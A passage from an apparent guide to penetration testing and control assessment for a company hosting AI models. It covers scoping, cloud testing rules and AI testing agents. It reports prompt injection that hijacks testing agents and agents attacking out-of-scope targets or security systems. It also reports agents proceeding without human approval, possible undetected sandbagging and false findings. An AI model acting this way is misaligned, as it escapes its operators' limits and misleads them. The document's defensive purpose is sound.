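The effort a test takes depends on more than the number of systems. Scarfone and colleagues note that a mixed environment takes more effort because it requires more skills and tools, and that working alongside the company's staff also adds time. An AI company that serves models on three types of processor should expect to pay more than one that uses a single type. Scarfone and colleagues also suggest postponing a test until a major upgrade is complete. A company that releases every week can't wait for a quiet period, so the testers should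 record which version they attacked.

Financial firms under the European rules must allow at least 12 weeks for the active part of a threat-led test, which gives the testers time to move slowly and avoid detection. Gathering intelligence about likely attackers typically takes another four weeks. A conventional penetration test of one environment can be much shorter, because the testers have less to test and may not need to hide.

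### Data the testers will see or leave behind

Prompts can contain medical histories, contracts and passwords. If a provider logs prompts, a tester who gains access to the logs can read all of this. The provider can create a few fake customers whose data contains recognisable text, and tell the testers to search only for that text. Testers may still come across a real customer's data. Microsoft requires people who test its services to stop immediately when this happens, report the access, delete the data and not share it. The rules of engagement should set the same procedure, and a date by which the testers must destroy their notes and files.

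If the company uses conversations or user ratings to train its models, hostile test prompts may end up in the training data and could change a later model's behaviour. Someone has to mark the test accounts in advance and exclude them from every training set, including sets that contractors prepare. False documents that testers add to a search index also have to be marked and removed, because a customer's assistant might retrieve one months later.

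A partner that hosts the model may also keep copies of prompts and answers. Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service, offers models from several developers. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI*, the service doesn't share prompts and answers with those developers or use them to train base models. But according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 is kept for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may review whatever its filters flag. Some eligible business customers are exempt until the end of 2026. Test prompts that imitate attacks are quite likely to trigger such filters, so they should contain only invented data.

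### When to stop and whom to call

The rules should set measurable limits wherever possible. *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing*, from the security firm Praetorian, limits its testers to trying common passwords at most once per account per hour. An AI company could also limit accelerator time and require testers to pause when response time exceeds a set threshold. These limits should also apply to any AI agents the testers use.

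Testing should stop immediately if real customer data appears, the service becomes unstable, or the testers reach a system outside the scope or find signs of another intruder. A serious weakness may not require the test to stop, but the testers should tell the company about it without waiting for the final report. For example, if a public address gives access to the model weights, the company needs to know the same day.

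The testers need phone numbers for someone who can answer at any hour and has authority to halt the test, and for that person's deputy. The company needs a similar contact on the testing team. In a secret test, a member of the control team should be ready to step in before the defenders shut down the service or call the police. The company should also watch the email address registered with its cloud provider. AWS sends questions about suspected abuse of Bedrock there, and it may suspend a customer who doesn't reply.

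### When someone else hosts the model

A company that rents its machines can't authorise an attack on all of them. AWS's *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock* describes the usual division of security duties, known as shared responsibility. AWS protects the infrastructure, and outside auditors regularly test that protection. The customer is responsible for its own use of the service, and those duties vary by service.

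The large cloud providers let customers test their own resources without prior approval. Microsoft dropped its approval requirement for Azure in June 2017, and AWS requires none for penetration tests of resources in a customer's own account. Google's *Cloud Security FAQ* requires no notice if the test affects only the customer's own projects. An outside testing firm still needs written authorisation from the customer, and Microsoft won't give it on the customer's behalf.

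There are exceptions, so the company has to check each service and region. Azure's documentation for China repeats that approval isn't needed, but then asks customers to apply for it at least seven days ahead. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* limits the general permission to listed services. Amazon's contact-centre product isn't on the list, and AWS's *Load and penetration / security testing policies for Connect Customer* prohibits customers from running penetration tests on it because of the risk of damage.

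Some activities need permission even within the customer's own account. AWS asks customers to submit a request before red-team exercises, simulated phishing and malware tests, and to give at least 14 business days' notice of network stress tests above its limits. A penetration test with a secret element could arguably fall under either policy, so asking first is safer. AWS's *DDoS Simulation Testing Policy* requires an approved partner for simulated floods of traffic. Microsoft forbids customers from running denial-of-service tests of any kind and refers them to specialist firms.

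Microsoft's rules also cover its AI services. Microsoft encourages people to try to break out of an AI system's boundaries within their own accounts, but prohibits them from extracting weights or training data that don't belong to them. A company that runs its own model on an Azure machine can therefore test whether its weights can be extracted, but it can't run that test on a model that Microsoft hosts.

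Anyone who finds a flaw in Microsoft's own systems must stop after an initial proof of concept and report it, without looking further into the network. This restriction is fair, but it stops the test partway through the chain of attack. The company being tested can partly make up for this by assuming that the provider's layer has failed, giving the testers equivalent access inside its own account, and letting them continue from there.

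| Who runs the model | What the customer can test | What needs permission | What the customer must take from reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer, on rented machines | Its inference server, stored weights, network rules and accounts | Large stress tests; on AWS, also red-team exercises | Security of the buildings, the provider's staff and the separation between rented machines |
| A cloud provider, as a managed service | Its application, access keys, permissions and handling of answers | Any test of a service outside the provider's general permission | Security of the weights and serving software, and separation between customers |
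| The model's developer, over the internet | Its application, access keys and handling of answers | Tests of the developer's own systems | Nearly everything behind the public address |

Developers publish their own terms for outside testers. OpenAI has a process for requesting authorisation. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* forbids attempts to trick its staff and attacks that would compromise other people's accounts. A customer that wants the right to inspect a supplier would still have to negotiate it in its contract.

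Reports from a provider may give little detail. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* for OpenAI, which covers 11 to 15 December 2023, lists the tests and their scope but omits the findings and refers readers to a separate audit report for the repair process. A customer could use the summary to confirm that a test happened, but would need to ask OpenAI for something newer and more detailed before relying on its separation between customers.

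### A one-page scope for a hosted model

Suppose a company of 80 people has adapted an open model using private data and now serves it to businesses from rented machines on AWS. Its assistant searches documents that customers upload and can send messages for them. A few customers use another developer's model through Bedrock instead. The company hires two testers for 20 working days, which gives it 40 tester-days. The page that its chief executive signs might look like this, with technical details in an appendix:

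| Decision | What the parties agree |
|---|---|
| Systems | Gateway, inference servers, weight storage, customer document store, logs, build pipeline, package repository, secrets store, administration tools and the AWS account |
| Objectives | Read a marker file beside the weights; read a false document in a second test customer's account; put a harmless changed file on the detached server; make the assistant send a false document to an outside address |
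| Starting positions | An ordinary customer account; an engineer's account and laptop without administrator rights; a program running inside one inference server |
| Knowledge | Testers receive design documents and source code on day one; the security team knows the dates |
| Environment | Live service for checks of access; one detached server for anything that might cause a crash or alter software |
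| Data | False customers only; no test data in training; testers delete their copies 30 days after the report |
| Stop conditions | Real customer data, an unstable service, access outside the scope, or signs of another intruder |
| Contacts | Head of infrastructure and a deputy, at any hour; the lead tester; AWS Security for flaws in AWS itself |

They divide the time as follows:

| Part of the test | Tester-days |
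|---|---:|
| Reading documents, preparing accounts and recording the normal state | 4 |
| Attacks from the customer account | 8 |
| Attacks from the engineer's account | 10 |
| Attacks from inside one inference server | 8 |
| Attempts to mislead the assistant | 5 |
| Report and discussion with engineers | 5 |
| **Total** | **40** |

The engineer's account gets the most time because it may give access to the build pipeline, the secrets store and the administration tools. Five days is tight but workable for testing the assistant. Six scenarios with 59 attempts each make 354 runs, which would take about 12 hours if run one after another at two minutes each. The testers will need most of the five days to design the scenarios and check the results by hand.

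The same page lists what the test leaves out:

| Exclusion | Reason | Risk left untested |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding the service with traffic | AWS requires a separate arrangement | An attacker could cause a long outage |
| AWS's own infrastructure and Bedrock | The company has no right to test them | A flaw or a dishonest employee at AWS could expose weights or prompts |
| Real customers' accounts | Privacy | One customer's unusual settings could expose its documents |
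| Phishing and office break-ins | The engineer's account stands in for a successful attack | Staff could be easy to deceive, and might not report it |
| The training cluster | The company plans a separate test in three months | A thief could copy the weights from where the company made them |
| The outside monitoring service | The supplier hasn't given permission | Prompts in its records could leak |
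| Harmful answers to customers' own requests | Another team tests the model | Customers could misuse the model without breaking in |

The training cluster is the hardest of these exclusions to justify. It holds the same weights as the live service, so a thief could take them from there and bypass all the defences the company has just paid to test. If three months is too long to wait, the company could move two days of testing from the customer account to checking who can read the cluster's storage. The chief executive should make that decision before signing, since the testers can't decide on their own to look there later.

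## Choosing the testers, including AI agents

The 80-person company in that example hired two outside testers, but its own engineers could have done the work. They already know the build pipeline, so they wouldn't need days of reading. But the engineer who created the pipeline's service account is probably the least likely to question it, and may not want to report a colleague's mistake to the chief executive. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, see a similar problem when developers test their own models, because pace and commercial pressure can leave blind spots despite good intentions.

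An outside firm has seen the security mistakes other companies make and has less reason to play down anyone's failures. But it charges for the days it spends learning the system, and it leaves with detailed notes on how to break in.

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders who report valid flaws. It attracts people with varied skills, but they mostly see the public parts of the service, and someone has to read every report. The maintainers of cURL, a networking tool that billions of devices use, stopped paying bounties in early 2026 after AI-generated reports overwhelmed them. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), they had already tried submission forms and reputation checks without success.

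A company can also use an AI agent, a language model that runs security tools, reads the output and decides what to try next. Many outside firms already use AI. According to *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026), research by CREST, a body that accredits testing firms, found that 81 per cent of firms offering threat-led penetration tests use AI beyond experiments, though with limited autonomy. A company that hires such a firm should therefore ask which models it uses and where it sends the data.

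| Tester | Independence | Knowledge of the system | Breadth | Cost | Risk created by access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Low; may be checking its own work | High | Limited by staff time and habits | Salaries, and time away from other work | Small, since staff often have the access already |
| Outside firm | Fairly high, though the client pays | Low at first | Thorough within an agreed scope | High per day | A thief could steal the testers' accounts or notes |
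| Bug bounty | High | Low | Many skills, mostly on public systems | A reward per valid flaw, plus time to read every report | Low if hunters use ordinary accounts |
| AI agent | Depends on who runs it and whose model it uses | Low until it has the code and documents | Many machines at once, but uneven | Low per hour, plus supervision and checking | High, because it acts quickly and hostile text can steer it |

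Few studies have compared AI agents with human testers on live systems, so it is hard to decide how much of the testing to give an agent.

### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS on one network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested AI agents and ten professionals on a university network with about 8,000 machines. They paid each professional $2,000, gave them student-level accounts and asked for at least ten hours' work. They also built an agent called ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model divides the job among sub-agents and a separate component tries to reproduce each finding. They ran one version on GPT-5 and the other on a mixture of models from several developers, and counted only each version's first ten hours in the comparison.

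The mixed version came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It submitted 11 findings, of which nine were valid. The GPT-5 version also submitted 11, but only six were valid. Eight of the professionals made no false reports. The scoring gave extra credit for technically difficult attacks. By number of valid findings alone, the mixed version would have come third, behind two professionals with 13 each.

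Some of the agent's mistakes would be obvious to a person. ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server returned "200 OK", but the server had sent it back to the login page. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take over a Windows machine through a remote-control web page. ARTEMIS struggled with the graphical interface, reported some minor misconfigurations on the same page and moved on. But it also broke into an older server. None of the professionals managed this, because their browsers would not load a page with such outdated encryption.

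Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that ARTEMIS had missed, and it found each of them at least once. Its main difficulty was apparently knowing where to look. The professionals missed flaws too, and most flaws were each found by only one or two people. That is a good reason to use more than one kind of tester, or at least to change testers from time to time.

The GPT-5 version cost about $18 an hour and the mixed version $59, compared with $60 for a professional. These figures leave out supervision. A researcher watched the agents at all times, and someone from the university's IT department monitored the network. If the researcher also costs $60 an hour, the cheaper agent and the researcher together cost about $78 an hour, more than the professional. A company would save money only if one person could safely watch several agents.

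The study was shorter than most penetration tests, which last one or two weeks, and had too few participants for firm statistical conclusions. The IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked, so the results provide little evidence about whether an agent could avoid detection.

### From known flaws to working attacks

Models have improved a great deal since then. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could turn a known flaw into a working attack. Its 898 cases come from real flaws in ordinary programs, in the Linux kernel and in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The agent receives the source code and an input that triggers the flaw, and has two hours to run unauthorised code and retrieve a secret value. A second AI agent checks that the attack used the assigned flaw.

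In May 2026, the two best models with standard defences switched off were Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with 157 successes, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with 120. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful cases with the defences on, the totals fell to 45 and 21. Standard defences can therefore stop many of these attacks, but not all.

Scores rose quickly over the next few months. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model, released in September, scored 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym, against 30.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, both without production safeguards. These scores may overstate the models' ability, because ExploitGym uses old flaws that could have been described in their training data. The security firm Irregular used current products with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with Sol's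 34. Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used open-source database that let it run commands on the server.

Neither model solved any of Irregular's hardest challenges, and Astra had no success against fully hardened targets. But in OpenAI's own expert-led tests, which used different targets and conditions, Astra broke into a hardened browser and operating system. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI let the model use up to 64 sub-agents, and that the browser attack took 29 hours, plus 12 more to adapt it to the official release.

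An agent that can do this could help a company decide which known flaws to repair first. If a scanner lists 200 flaws, the agent could try to exploit each one on a copy of the server. But ExploitGym gives the agent the flaw at the start, unlike a live test. And someone trying to steal the model's weights may need only a badly protected storage key, not a software flaw.

Such a theft also takes several steps, and agents have struggled with multi-step attacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, built a simulated 32-step attack on a company. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Mythos completed it in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two. Markovic's *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (2026) describes a review of 111 studies, which found that agents lose track of credentials, sessions and routes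 between stages. This weakness may be shrinking, since Astra's average success rate on Irregular's own multi-stage scenarios was 59 per cent, up from Sol's 27.

### Checking an agent's results

If agents are right as often as the two versions of ARTEMIS, between 9 and 23 of every 50 findings would be false. A person should reproduce each finding from a clean start before engineers begin a repair. The final report needs checking too. *Agentic Security* (2026), written by the developers of one testing platform, describes how the platform produced a report that contradicted itself. The model had run out of room in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once, although nothing had crashed.

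A report that lists no weaknesses is harder to check than one that lists some. To test the agent, the company can plant ten weaknesses on a server that handles no customer traffic and count how many it finds. If the agent finds only three, the fact that it found nothing elsewhere is little evidence that the rest of the environment is secure. Finding all ten is encouraging, but people tend to plant the kinds of weakness they already know about, so the agent could still miss other kinds.

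The agent may also refuse to work. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any ExploitGym attack, and in 88 per cent of cases the filters blocked it before it used any tools. At launch, the public version of Astra would review code but refused to write demonstration attacks, although OpenAI planned to give defenders wider access. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) recounts that commercial models refused to analyse Hugging Face's attack logs during the July break-in, so the staff switched to an open-weight model on their own machines. A company should arrange suitable access before the test starts.

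### How a target can mislead an agent

A testing agent reads web pages, file names, error messages and logs on the systems it attacks, and instructions hidden in that text can mislead it (prompt injection). An AI production environment contains a lot of text from outsiders, including customers' prompts and uploaded documents. For example, an agent that opens a prompt log could find hostile instructions that a customer wrote months earlier for a different model.

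*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 open-source testing agents, assuming an attacker who controlled only the target. Misleading context on the target almost always got the agent to run the attacker's code on the agent's own machine, even when the context contained no explicit instruction. In 10 of the 12 systems, the attacker could then take over the computer of the person running the test. That computer may hold credentials for the whole environment, so the test itself could cause a breach.

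Newer models resist these tricks better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra withstood 99.79 per cent of hidden-instruction attacks in an internal test, up from 96.23 per cent for Sol. But an attacker who controls a target can try many times. If each attempt has an independent 0.21 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 19 per cent (1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰).

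In *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*, Rahul Dev T Y and Nath (2026) argue that chatbot safeguards don't suit penetration testing agents because they assume trusted input, a person watching and text-only output. Pasquini and colleagues recommend designing the system as if the model will behave maliciously, and limiting the damage it can do.

### Safeguards for a testing agent

An agent can also go too far when nobody is trying to mislead it. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult security tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to be available. Astra attacked simulated projects outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet use, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it. Clear instructions are therefore worth writing, but a company that runs thousands of tasks can't rely on them alone. Astra often suspected that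 it was in a simulation, so its behaviour on a real network might differ.

OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, without production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests (48 per cent in the later launch announcement) and Astra in none. OpenAI warns in the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

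The list of permitted targets should be in a firewall or proxy that the agent cannot change. This works well for whole machines, but less well for a gateway that serves every customer from one address. For such a gateway, the company has to rely on the permissions of the test account, which should cover only fake customers' data. The agent also needs a connection to the model that controls it. A relay on a separate machine can hold the key for that connection, so someone who hijacks the agent can't steal the key.

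The agent should have its own credentials that expire within hours, and it should never use a tester's personal account. Rate limits should apply to the agent as a whole, including its sub-agents. ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once, and if each tried one password per account per hour, together they could make eight guesses per account per hour and lock people out. Lin and colleagues also warn that large network scans can slow a service much as a denial-of-service attack would.

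Another machine should record every command and result where the agent cannot edit the record, so that engineers can use it to reproduce findings.

The ARTEMIS researchers could stop their agent in three independent ways: ending its process, shutting down its machine or cutting its network connection. A company should also be able to revoke the agent's credentials, and should try each method before the test begins. Stopping the agent doesn't undo its changes or end programs it has left running on a target, so someone has to clean up afterwards.

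The system should block some actions, such as changing a file on a shared system, until a person approves them. The agent can't be relied on to enforce this itself. In runs that the UK institute had selected as likely to produce violations, Astra tried to ask permission 81 per cent of the time, but in 27 per cent it went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

Commercial products offer some of these safeguards. *Picus launches autonomous penetration testing with controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a product that lets users set the scope, restrict destructive actions and stop the test. Buyers should ask whether software outside the model enforces those limits.

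### Giving outside testers access

Human testers need similar limits. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts on how developers can give outsiders access to closed models. They list seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safety measures
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that continues after the work ends

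One framework for model evaluators separately rates the risks of six kinds of access, from sending the model questions to using the computers it runs on. It divides responsibility for safeguards between the developer and the evaluator. Its principles also suit penetration testers, who should get only the access they need, for a limited time.

The company can give each tester a named account and a virtual machine inside its own environment, so that source code and findings can stay on machines it controls. The university gave testers this setup for the ARTEMIS study, with software that recorded what the professionals did. The company should let testers install their own tools, because a tester with only a web browser will miss a lot. The accounts should expire on the last day of the test, and someone should try to log in with them the next morning.

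### Developers that test with their own models

OpenAI wants its models to do much of this testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, during which the company strengthened and red-teamed its research environments. It was also investing in automation that would use its models to continuously test the boundaries of those environments with simulated attacks. The post gives no results from these tests. The outside studies by Irregular and the UK institute measured what Astra could attack and whether it stayed within its limits, so neither shows how hard it would be to steal OpenAI's weights.

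A developer that tests with its own model can keep its source code and knowledge of its weaknesses inside the company, and can repeat the test after every release. But the model may be testing barriers that are supposed to contain it. Gooding reports that OpenAI acknowledged that if Astra secretly underperformed in evaluations, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The UK institute saw no unprompted sabotage of safety research, but people or another model should still retest the barriers around the model.

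A second model would probably find different flaws as well. In ExploitGym, Mythos alone solved 56 cases and GPT-5.5 alone solved 26. But if the second model belongs to a competitor, the developer may be sending that competitor a list of its weaknesses. The developer can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines, though that model will probably be less capable.

The company of 80 people could keep its two outside testers and have them run an agent overnight on the detached server. At $59 an hour, ten nights of ten hours would cost $5,900. An engineer on call would get an alert whenever the firewall blocked a connection. If the testers spent an hour each morning reproducing the agent's findings, they would use a little more than one of their 40 tester-days.

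## Assessing controls through records, interviews and tests

A control assessment can find past failures that a penetration test misses, because assessors check how a safeguard worked over several months as well as whether it works today. Suppose the two testers and their agent attack for the full 20 days and never reach the weights. The chief executive still won't know whether an engineer gave a colleague access to them last spring without asking anyone. If the colleague lost that access in June, the testers had nothing left to find.

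The usual method comes from SP 800-53A (NIST, 2022), the companion to NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls. NIST published the current revision in January 2022 and patched it in November 2023.

### Turning a control into true-or-false statements

NIST words its controls as instructions, which can't be true or false. ATO Pathways' *An OSCAL Control* pairs the instruction to employ an independent penetration testing team with a statement that the organisation employs one. Assessors can confirm or refute that statement.

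Most controls need several statements. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) adapts the method for companies that hold sensitive government information, and divides a rule about administrator accounts into three statements: the company has defined who may hold such accounts, nobody else holds one, and the holders use ordinary accounts for ordinary work. The definition comes first because many NIST controls have blanks that each organisation fills in. If a company never wrote down who may be an administrator, assessors have nothing to compare its accounts with.

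Assessors then examine policies, logs and settings, interview the people who run or use the control, and test it by operating it under set conditions and comparing the result with what should happen. They can use each method to correct findings from the others. For example, a policy may require approval for every change, but an engineer may admit in an interview that nobody seeks approval at weekends, and a test may confirm that the system accepts unapproved changes.

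Ross and Pillitteri list many possible records and interviewees for each control, but assessors don't have to use them all. According to *800-53a*, a set of online notes on NIST's guide, the quality of an assessment depends on whether assessors have good reasons for the methods and evidence they choose, not on which ones they choose.

Assessors mark each statement "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". They also use the second label when they can't get enough information to decide, so a company that has lost its logs for March doesn't pass by default. Managers then judge the risk separately, and they may find that the weights are still well protected despite a failed control because another control blocks the same route.

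### How closely to look, and at how much

Depth and coverage determine how much work an assessment takes. Depth is how closely assessors look at each item, and coverage is how many items they look at and of which kinds. NIST gives both the same three possible values: basic, focused and comprehensive.

NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview* uses a different verb for each depth of assessment. At the basic level, assessors "review" a document for required content and obvious mistakes. At the focused level they "study" it, and at the comprehensive level they "analyze" whether it is correct, complete and consistent. Basic coverage uses a representative sample, focused coverage adds especially important items, and comprehensive coverage uses a still larger sample. NIST wrote these cases for an older edition of the catalogue and doesn't plan to update them, but recommends them as a model.

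A company can set depth and coverage separately. A script that checks every inference server for one setting has wide coverage and little depth. An engineer who spends two days reading the approval tool's source code examines one item in depth. A company should probably choose comprehensive depth for the few mechanisms that guard the weights, then use scripts to cover everything else.

### Good design and consistent operation

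Control CA-2 in SP 800-53 requires an organisation to assess whether its controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. The text of CA-2 is in *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring*, from FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal use.

A control can pass one of these tests and fail another. New rules in FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), which become mandatory in 2027, require cloud providers to supply evidence that their controls are both implemented and effective. In FedRAMP's example, a provider first confirms that its firewall rules are in place, then that the firewall is blocking traffic.

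Assessors can usually judge a control's design in a few days by reading the rule and trying the mechanism, but they need evidence from the whole review period to judge whether the control operated consistently. Starting with design makes sense because perfect compliance with a bad rule gives little protection. If an engineer can approve a request from their own second account, six months of complete approval records won't show that two people were ever involved.

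### Which catalogue to assess against

No finished control catalogue fully covers a hosted AI model. SP 800-53 covers ordinary infrastructure best, and most routes to the model's weights lie there. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* argues that AI security is closely tied to the underlying systems, and that many organisations already know how to apply and assess SP 800-53 controls.

The catalogue's weakness is that it leaves details for the organisation to fill in. The penetration testing control, CA-8, is one sentence with blanks for how often to test and which systems. A company could write "every three years" and "the public website", comply fully, and never test the systems that store its model weights. Assessors should therefore compare the entries with the attacker the company says it is defending against.

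FedRAMP requires providers in its Classes B to D to have an independent assessment every year and to have every applicable control assessed within three years. A control with a negative finding must be included in the next assessment. The lists of controls to assess each year include general enforcement of access rules but leave out two-party approval, which NIST calls dual authorization. A company that relies on two-party approval to protect its model weights should ask its assessors to add it.

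NIST has been working on versions of the catalogue for AI, called overlays, which select and adapt controls for a particular kind of system. It first hoped to publish a draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, but in January 2026 it issued an annotated outline for a workshop instead. In the outline, NIST (2026) planned public drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026 and a complete series in 2027 if resources allowed. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still had only the January outline as of its 20 October 2026 update.

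That update also renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). The change followed an executive order of 29 September that directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST left earlier documents unaltered, so anyone looking for them needs to search under both names.

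The outline covers only predictive AI, such as forecasting equipment failures and screening job applicants. It works through 11 controls and proposes 48 more, including CA-8, but NIST says the list isn't complete. Overlays for generative AI, AI developers and agents are due later. The developers' overlay is probably the most relevant to a company that guards private model weights.

The outline also assumes that an organisation already has NIST's "moderate" baseline in place, a preset selection of controls for systems of medium importance. Open Security Architecture, a site that reproduces the catalogue, lists independent penetration testers under the "high" baseline. A company that followed the outline could therefore end up with testers from its own engineering team.

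Assessors can already use some of the outline. Under least privilege, the principle of giving each person or program only the access it needs, NIST suggests separate identities for training pipelines, inference services and monitoring agents. It also suggests restricting each service account to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. An assessor could turn both suggestions into true-or-false statements in a few minutes.

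The AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, covers more of a hosted model. The version released in July 2025 has 243 control objectives in 18 domains, including one on model security, and divides responsibility among cloud providers, model providers and the companies that build applications. This division is useful where one company hosts another's model. But many of the objectives are broad, so assessors have to decide what evidence would show that each one is met.

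ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for managing AI within an organisation. Its 38 reference controls cover areas such as policies, impact assessments, data and suppliers. A company can meet the standard with a well-run process for AI risks, so an assessor would learn little from compliance about who can copy model weights. SP 800-53 is a better base for testing the production environment, and an assessor can check for gaps against the AI Controls Matrix.

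### One control through all three methods

Suppose the company of 80 people has a rule that a second person must approve every grant of access to its private weights before the access begins. Its approval tool recorded 140 grants between January and June. The assessors might write six statements:

1. The company has listed every place that holds the weights, including backups and the training cluster.
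2. It has named the people who may approve access.
3. The system blocks access until one of them, other than the requester, approves.
4. The same block applies to service accounts.
5. Any emergency exception has written conditions, and someone reviews each use.
6. Every other grant from January to June had an approval before access began.

The last statement concerns operation over time, and the others mostly concern design. The assessors could collect this evidence:

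| Method | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Examine | The written rule and list of approvers; the 140 approval records; current permissions on every copy of the weights; the cloud account's own log of permission changes |
| Interview | Two approvers, a recent requester, an engineer who works night shifts, and the administrator of the approval tool |
| Test | Request access and leave it unapproved; approve one's own request; approve from a second account belonging to the same person; use a former approver's account; change a permission directly in the cloud account |

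The tests can use a folder of dummy files with the same settings as the real one. In the interviews, the assessors should ask each approver to open a recent request and explain why they agreed to it. If one person approved 90 of the 140 requests, usually within ten seconds, all six statements may still be true, but that approver probably isn't checking anything. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* suggests rotating the duty among approvers to reduce the risk of collusion, and rotation might also reduce the number of requests approved without being checked.

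The evidence will rarely be perfectly clean. These are some likely exceptions and the conclusion that each supports:

| What the assessors find | What they can conclude |
|---|---|
| A ticket has no approval, but the tool's log has one dated before access began | The control worked, and the company should repair its record-keeping |
| An approval is dated two hours after access began | The control failed for that grant; the test of the block should reveal whether the design allows it |
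| An engineer approved a request from their own second account | The design is faulty, however many other grants were correct |
| One person opened access during an outage at 3 a.m. | Acceptable if the rule allowed it and someone reviewed it; otherwise a failure |
| A deployment script gave a service account access without a request | The rule doesn't cover programs in practice, so statement 4 is false |
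| Several engineers share an approved account | One approval admitted an unknown number of people |
| Two weeks of logs are missing | Nobody can say whether the control worked in those weeks, so statement 6 is "other than satisfied" |

NIST's catalogue allows for outages with an "audited override", which lets named roles bypass an access control under conditions set in advance and records the bypass. A company whose rule covers "every grant" with no such exception will, in an emergency, either break the rule or leave the service down while an engineer looks for a colleague to approve access.

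### What a clean sample is worth

Assessors who check grants by hand usually take a sample. If a share *p* of all grants broke the rule and the assessors pick *n* grants at random, the chance that they find none that broke the rule is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Auditors often use samples of about 25. If 10 per cent of grants broke the rule, a sample of 25 would miss all of them about 7 per cent of the time (0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.07). If 5 per cent did, that would rise to 28 per cent. As with repeated attacks on a model, ruling out a failure rate of 5 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence takes a sample of 59 with no violations. Ruling out a rate of 1 per cent or more takes 299.

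The formula assumes a large population. With only 140 grants, each one the assessors check leaves noticeably fewer unchecked, and 48 clean samples would be enough to rule out seven or more failures. The sample also has to be random. The arithmetic doesn't apply if the company chooses the records or the assessors take them all from one quiet week.

A single failure changes the result considerably. If one grant in a sample of 59 lacked approval, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 8 per cent. The assessors should find out why the approval was missing before sampling more records, since one broken script may account for dozens of failures.

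Sampling works well for checking whether staff follow a routine, but it can easily miss a single improper access grant, which may be all a thief needs. If one grant in 1,000 was improper, a random sample of 59 would miss it about 94 per cent of the time. Where the records are digital, a script can compare every grant with its approval. FedRAMP allows representative samples if the provider explains them, but notes that many modern cloud services can check most of their security measures automatically and don't need to sample.

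### When the log leaves out the bypasses

Now suppose that an administrator gave 12 more people access by changing permissions directly in the cloud account. The approval tool has no record of these grants because the administrator didn't use it. Of the 152 grants, 12 were improper, or about 8 per cent. By the formula, a sample of 59 should miss all the improper grants less than 1 per cent of the time. But the assessors drew their sample from the tool's 140 records, so they would miss all 12 even if they checked every record.

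The remedy is to start from the access and work back to the approval. The assessors list everyone and everything that can read the weights now, add every permission change in the cloud account's log since January, and look for a matching approval for each. They need the change log because someone could have gained access in February and lost it in March. They can also check the logs of who read the files, which may reveal a route that involved no new permission, such as a shared password.

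The cloud account's log could be incomplete too. NIST recommends assessing controls first when later work depends on them, so the assessors should start with logging here. They can make an unapproved change to the dummy folder and see whether it appears in the log. They should also find out who can switch logging off or delete entries. myctrl.tools' *AU-9(5) Dual Authorization* reproduces a NIST control that requires two people to approve moving or deleting audit records. Without something like it, an administrator who bypassed the approval tool could also erase the evidence.

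### SOC 2 and ISO 27001 reports

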